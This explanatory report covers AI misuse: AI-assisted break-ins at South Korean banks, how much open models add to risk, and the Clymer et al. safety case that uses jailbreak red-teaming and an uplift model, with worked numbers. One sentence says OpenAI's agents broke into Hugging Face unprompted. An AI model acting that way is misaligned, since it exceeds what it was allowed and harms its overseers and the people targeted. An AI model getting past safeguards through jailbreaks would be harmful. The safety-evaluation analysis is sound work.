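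### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

In the autumn of 2026, an attacker used several of these routes at once in a series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions. The American security firm CrowdStrike found the servers behind the break-ins and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker had left folders containing records of AI sessions open to the internet.

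*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker's main tool was ARTEX, a free, open-source program from China that directs AI models to carry out penetration tests. The attacker connected it to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and ran other sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike believes the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026).

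It is unclear how much Anthropic's own model contributed. Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude to help find Telegram groups that might buy the stolen data. But Claude Code can run on other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny notes that the findings do not identify the model for every session.

South Korean regulators have confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, with the personal information of roughly 100,000 people exposed (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). CrowdStrike has not confirmed how many of the incidents this attacker caused. It thinks the suspect may be a 26-year-old in the Chinese province of Guangdong (The Straits Times, 2026, *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*), but it cannot confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*).

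Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, described the attacker as relatively unskilled. When Moon asked what AI had enabled this person to do, Meyers answered, "All of it."

*Papers at the Front Door*, a newsletter article (Avis, 2026), relays CrowdStrike's finding that the attacker also asked an AI assistant to write a security researcher's CV listing the results of the campaign. The results were real, so an employer reading the CV would have seen evidence of successful break-ins, but not that they were crimes because no bank had agreed to them. The CV alone should not have satisfied Anthropic's higher tiers, but an AI could also write the description of security work that individuals submit for the lowest tier.

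Avis argues that a register of AI users would have done no better at finding the suspect, who was traced through files left in the open. That is a fair point about this case, but the next attacker may not leave such files exposed. A register would also have to stop unregistered people from using ARTEX, which anyone can download for free.

### How much open models add

Defenders of open models reply that criminals already had search engines, hacking tools and other models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the right measure is the additional risk (often called *uplift*) compared with what is already available. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured it.

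In July 2026 there was still decent evidence that open models added little to the most serious kind of hacking. American and British government testers gave Kimi K3, then a leading open model, 41 tasks that involved attacking hardened software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome. The most capable closed models, with safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

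That evidence was soon out of date, because GLM-5.3 was released the following month and more than doubled its predecessor's score on the same benchmark. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is direct evidence that a freely downloadable model can do skilled work cheaply, though the experiment did not test how many criminals would use one this way.

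Once GLM-5.3 is public, each later open model of equal ability appears to add almost no risk by this comparison. If each developer compares its model only with the last one released, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. A fairer comparison would include a scenario in which several developers had held back.

### Checks on physical inputs

Some attacks need physical materials as well as a computer. To make a virus from a description of its genes, a person needs DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised suppliers. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare orders with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work even when an AI developer cannot verify its users, and whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

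Experiments suggest that screening orders can be effective, but that many suppliers do it poorly. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, in a study led by Microsoft, showed that screening software missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. But in 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A determined buyer needs only one careless supplier, so a voluntary scheme protects much less well than its average member's screening would suggest.

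Nor do physical checks reach the other cases here. The South Korean attacker needed no restricted material, and neither did Grok's users.

### Stronger defences

The remaining reply is that society should make itself harder to attack, since it cannot control who has the models. The South Korean cases give this some support. Meyers said that AI made the attacks possible but that poor security let them succeed. The attacker got in through systems for employees and loan brokers, which the banks may have tested less thoroughly than their central systems. CrowdStrike has an interest in this conclusion because it sells security services, but ordinary precautions would plausibly have stopped an unskilled attacker, with or without AI.

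Open models' lag behind closed models helps here, because defenders can use the best models before most attackers have anything similar, as Project Glasswing's partners did. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders can repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. A head start of six and a half months would leave 22% of the flaws unrepaired when an equally capable open model arrives, while a head start of four months would leave 40%.

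A flaw still has to be repaired after it is found, and the Firefox experiment shows how the repair itself can help an attacker exploit the flaw before users install it. A large bank may update within days, but a small clinic with old equipment may take years, so it gains little from a head start.

Defences of this kind also protect systems better than they protect people. A bank can fix its loan brokers' website, but a woman whose photograph is already public has no similar way to prevent its misuse.

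## Safety cases that do not assume a qualified user

A provider that cannot check most of its users can still argue that its model is acceptably safe, but the argument has to hold even if some users are hostile. The usual approach is to assume that attackers have limited time. The provider then tries to show that getting past its safeguards takes so much of that time that few attackers succeed who would have failed without the model.

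In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote out a complete argument of this kind for a hypothetical developer that offers an AI assistant online and keeps control of the model. Several of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. Tests have already shown that the assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer cannot argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. The paper does not specify the kind of harm, although some of the evidence in the example concerns pathogens.

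The attacker in the safety case is a *novice*, a person working alone with little or no relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000. An *attempt* means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.

### The top claim and its support

The developer's top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold, T. The developer might express T as expected deaths or damage per year.

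Unlike AortaGeomRecon's top goal, which assumes good intentions, this claim has no condition about the user. It is false if hostile people cause enough harm with the assistant, even if they clearly broke the usage policy.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant could push the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities |
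| Tests of the safeguards give a cautious estimate of the risk up to one month ahead | Paid testers, a mathematical model and expert judgement |
| That estimate is below T | The result of the calculation |
| If the risk is heading above T, the developer will correct it within one month | The developer's procedures |
| The safeguards will stay in place and keep working | The same procedures, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards |

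The last claim would fail at once for an open-weight model.

Much of this evidence is expert judgement, which is weaker than a bench test. It is still better than an assumption, because a reviewer can ask the experts for their reasons and dispute a particular estimate.

Clymer and colleagues set aside the possibility that the model misbehaves in rare cases, partly on the grounds that the assistant could not cause large-scale harm on its own. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. A developer writing the same case today would need stronger evidence to set that possibility aside.

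### Paying people to break the safeguards

The hypothetical developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers on requests and answers. It suspends and then bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, reports the worst cases to the authorities, and checks users' identities. It also pays people who report a *jailbreak*, an input that gets past the safeguards, and retrains its models every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has found.

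To test an assistant's safeguards, experts first write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker would need to ask. A red team then tries to get useful answers. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the assistant would have given without safeguards. The result is a curve for each red team member showing how many requests they got answered in a given number of hours.

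Testers' financial incentives affect how much their results prove. A tester who owned shares in the company might prefer not to find a flaw that would delay a release, so the developer ensures that no tester has such an interest. It hires contractors for their skill at getting past safeguards, pays them a wage plus a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, and drops those who do much worse than the others. Members of the public can also take part, but earn money only when they succeed.

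Testers have some advantages over real attackers. They can start with whichever requests are easiest, while an attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. They also know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would, and can use the same outside resources. If skilled people with these advantages need 40 hours per answer, most novices would probably need at least as long.

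Once the assistant is public, thousands of people will be looking for ways around its safeguards, and any of them may publish one. The developer therefore keeps the red team working after release and lets it use whatever other people have found.

#### Identity checks that make bans stick

Bans would distort the main test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team measures how long a banned person needs to get another account. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods that paid testers cannot try.

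For example, a tester might get ten requests answered in 30 hours and trigger three bans. If anyone can open a new account in 15 minutes, the total is 30 hours and 45 minutes. If an identity check means each new account takes 20 hours to get, the total is 90 hours.

The identity check nearly tripled the effort an attacker needs, though it established nothing about the user's competence or intent. Clymer and colleagues include identity checks to add this effort, and because a banned user who tries to return is likely to arouse suspicion. The developer counts only the delay, so even an imperfect check has some value, which the developer has measured.

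### From hours to harm

The number of hours needed to get an answer does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Forty hours for each answer would discourage someone acting on a whim, but perhaps not someone prepared to spend a year. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They wrote that red teams could measure how hard it was to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needed more research.

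Clymer and colleagues propose an *uplift model* for that step, which calculates how much the guarded assistant adds to the yearly risk.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts |
| f_T(t) | How the time that attackers are willing to spend varies between attempts | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds without the assistant | Experts |
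| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with a guarded assistant | Calculated below |
| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day to an unguarded assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time spent getting r requests past the safeguards | The red team |

The yearly risk without the assistant is:

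R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of every length. Multiplying it by the number of attempts and the damage from each success gives the expected damage. The risk with the guarded assistant has the same form:

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The uplift, U, is the difference:

U = R(post) − R(none)

No one can observe p_post directly, so the developer works it out from the red team's results:

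p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who gets *Q* answers a day from an unguarded assistant needs *r/Q* days to get *r* answers. Safeguards add *E(r)* to that time but don't change the attacker's chance of success once they have the answers. Safeguards therefore work by slowing the attacker down, so an attacker with a fixed amount of time makes less progress.

The paper's printed formula for R(none) mistakenly uses p_pre, the success curve with an unguarded assistant. Clymer and colleagues define R(none) as the risk with no assistant and define p_none for that purpose, so the formula above uses p_none. As printed, the formula would give an unguarded assistant an uplift of zero, however dangerous it was.

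### A worked example

These figures are invented and much too high for a real catastrophe, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Twenty people a year each spend 100 days on an attempt. Each person's chance of success is 2% without AI and 10% with an unguarded assistant. With the assistant, the chance is proportional to the number of requests it answers, and safeguards double the time each request takes. An attacker therefore gets as many answers in 100 days as an unguarded assistant would give in 50, so the chance of success falls from 10% to 5%.

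If D is set to 1, the formulas count successful attacks:

| | Chance of success | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2% | 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 | |
| Unguarded assistant | 10% | 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Guarded assistant | 5% | 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 | 0.6 |

If T were one additional success a year, the developer could release the guarded assistant but not the unguarded one. Under the misprinted formula, R(none) would be 2.0, so the guarded assistant would appear to *prevent* one attack a year.

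If safeguards made each request take five times as long, the chance of success would fall to 2% and the uplift to zero. With longer delays, the formula gives a negative uplift, which is unrealistic because an attacker would stop using an assistant that only slowed them down.

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the guarded case | Uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Safeguards triple the time for each request | 0.27 |
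| Early answers help most, so half the answers give an 8% chance | 1.2 |
| The assistant's reputation attracts another 20 attackers | 1.6 |

In the last row, the extra attackers cancel the whole benefit of the safeguards. The uplift model leaves out this effect because it uses the same number of attempts for the world with the assistant and the world without it. A developer who set *a* to 40 as a precaution would still get only 1.2, because the formula would add the extra attackers to both worlds. The developer needs a separate number of attempts for each world.

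The uplift model makes six assumptions, one of which is that the number of attempts is fixed. Another is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so the model would not account for an assistant that suggested a more destructive plan. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

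### The one-month rule

Safeguards that pass every test before release can fail suddenly afterwards. The worst case is a *universal jailbreak*, a method anyone can copy that gets the assistant to answer almost any request. The developer therefore commits to repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant before the estimated risk passes the threshold T.

Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this response and say the figure is arbitrary. To find out whether a given delay is short enough, the developer simulates a release in which novices begin attempts at random times and the safeguards stop working on a chosen day. In their example, attackers who were partway through an attempt still had a lot to do, so the risk took three months to pass the threshold and a one-month response would have been fast enough.

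In the worked example, five or six misuse attempts are under way at any time. Losing the safeguards for a full year would add one expected success, so a safeguard failure lasting 30 days adds about 0.08 expected successes, and one lasting 90 days adds about 0.25.

This rule is workable when attacks are slow. But an unguarded GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than a day to break into the AI Security Institute's simulated network, so a month would leave time for dozens of such attacks. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of safety case is difficult to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem.

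This gap is serious because cybersecurity is where the access tiers are most developed. A developer could shorten its response time from a month to minutes by suspending accounts automatically, but it would have to recognise the attack while it was happening. Otherwise, the developer has to show that the safeguards are very unlikely to fail at all, which is much harder to do with a red team.

### What a verified attacker costs

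Clymer and colleagues mention verified access in an appendix. A developer could, for instance, give university virologists abilities that it withholds from the public, and ban any who break its terms. Their safety case does not cover such users, though the worked example can include them.

Suppose that one of the 20 attackers gets verified access to the unguarded assistant:

U = 19 × (0.05 − 0.02) + 1 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65

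The tier has raised the uplift from 0.6 to 0.65. Whether that increase is worth accepting depends on how honest members use their access. Clymer and colleagues point out that the same model can account for better defences, because they lower either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does.

With one attacker in the tier, there are 1.05 expected successes a year instead of 1.00. If defenders use the tier to prevent a share *x* of all successful attacks, the tier reduces the total risk when:

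1.05 × (1 − x) < 1.00

This requires *x* to be more than about 4.8%. The required share rises with the number of attackers who get in.

| Attackers in the tier | Uplift before any defensive benefit | Share of successful attacks that defenders must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 20 | 1.60 | 50% |

If all 20 applied, a check that stopped 90% of malicious applicants would leave two in the tier.

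When judging how much a special-access tier helps defenders, the developer should count only what they could not have achieved with the ordinary assistant. In cybersecurity, preventing an extra 5% or 10% of attacks seems plausible, since a defender with a better model can find and repair a flaw within days. In biology, a researcher may need years to turn special access into a vaccine, and an attacker could act sooner. The tier may still be worthwhile for its medical benefits, but the developer would then have to justify it on those grounds.

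OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. This is a good reason to admit defenders quickly, but a developer still has to estimate *x*.

The example also understates the tier's risk in one respect, because attackers who pass a credential check are more likely to be trained professionals than novices. Suppose a malicious professional has a 20% chance of success with the guarded assistant and a 50% chance with the unguarded one. Admitting that person adds 0.3 expected successes, six times as many as admitting a novice.

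### A two-part case for a tiered service

A provider with a public service and a verified tier could combine two arguments under one top claim, that the service as a whole does not raise the risk above T. One argument covers the general public and assumes nothing about them. The other covers verified users and has to support its claims about them.

| | General public | Verified users |
|---|---|---|
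| View of the users | Some are hostile, and nobody knows which | Some may be hostile, and the provider must show that there are few |
| Claim | Safeguards slow attackers enough to keep the uplift within the public's share of T | The expected number of hostile members, and the extra harm each could do, keep the uplift within the tier's share of T |
| Evidence | Red-team results, tests of bans, the uplift model | Fake applications that test the vetting, records of stolen accounts, monitoring, and an uplift model for trained attackers |
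| Purpose of identity checks | To make bans stick | To make bans stick, and to match credentials to the right person |
| Response to bad news | Repair the safeguards or restrict the public service | Suspend the member, tighten the vetting or close the tier |

The two shares must add up to no more than T. In the worked example, the public service contributes 0.57 and the tier 0.08. An attacker the provider rejects goes back into the public group, so the provider cannot count the rejection as a prevented attack.

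A safety case should put a number on its claim about verified users, such as "we expect no more than two hostile members at a time". Fake applications and investigations could show this claim to be wrong, whereas no evidence can support "our verified users mean well". The provider should also add a margin to the estimate for tricks that the fake applications did not test.

The provider also has to show that people outside the tier can't use its special access. Secure logins and the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI place on members' products would be evidence of this.

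If the provider cannot put a convincing upper limit on how many members are hostile, it can treat everyone in the tier as potentially hostile and keep safeguards against the worst requests. Vetting would then justify removing only safeguards whose failure the provider could tolerate.

### What the method leaves out

The argument for the general public covers novices. The curves for a lone amateur do not apply to a criminal gang or a government, which has more money, skill and people. The developer needs a separate argument for these attackers, perhaps that they gain little because they already have the expertise.

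It also covers only one route to harm, while a general-purpose model may offer many, and ten routes that each stay just below T can together add almost ten times T. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are unusually easy or especially close to harmless work. If a red team cannot get those answered, it probably could not get other requests of the same kind answered either. That inference seems fair within one category, such as malware, but a result for malware requests is weak evidence about requests involving pathogens.

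The uncertain inputs are harder to handle. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Developers have few past catastrophes from which to estimate *a* or D, and a developer that wants to release its product has a reason to choose low figures. But if a developer doubles each of six multiplied inputs to be safe, the estimate comes out 64 times too high, and the developer may restrict a useful product unnecessarily.

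The model is more reliable for comparing two versions of a service than for predicting the number of attacks. In the worked example, the share of attacks that defenders must prevent depends on the fraction of attackers who get into the tier and how much the unguarded assistant helps them, but not on *a* or D. Two people who disagree about how common attacks are could therefore still agree on whether the tier is worth having.

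### What AI companies do now

Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an *inability* case, the developer shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so it does not matter who the user is. In a *red-teamed* case, the model has the ability, and the developer argues from stress tests that the safeguards are sufficient. The developer may give testers full details of the safeguards, or a deliberately weakened version to attack, because a real attacker might put in more effort than they can.

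"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" treats vetted access as one of several safeguards, one that gives attackers fewer opportunities to reach a dangerous capability. Where there is no adversary, according to the paper, ordinary engineering practices such as testing should drastically reduce the risk.

Developers can no longer make inability cases for some leading models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) appeared alongside news that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, bars the release of any model that reaches even the lower "High" level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. This standard serves the same purpose as T, but it doesn't give outsiders a number to check.

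OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases by name, starting with training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines deal with models that misbehave during training, not with hostile customers.

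In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's approach from training to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. EconoTimes reports that outside parties test the most capable models' protections against misuse, and that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

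The same document covers hostile users. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers to block dangerous requests, then AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse afterwards. These investigations can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps against an attacker who spreads requests across them. OpenAI also counts its vetted programmes, Daybreak for cybersecurity and Rosalind for the life sciences, among its protections against attackers. In a two-part case, most of these measures would support the argument about the public, and the vetted programmes would need a separate argument.

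Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess how much catastrophic risk its systems pose given their abilities and its safeguards. This is close to what Clymer and colleagues try to estimate with R(post). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers and outside researchers are beginning to explore documents modelled on safety cases and ways to estimate the remaining risk from safeguard tests.

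In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The hypothetical developer follows the same rule and does not release a model if the safeguards are too weak for its abilities.

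Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. The developers also decide when the safeguards are good enough, and a delay costs them money. Amodei proposes legislation to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. These evaluators could check the red team's results and the uplift model's estimates, as an independent assessor checks a steering supplier's bench tests.
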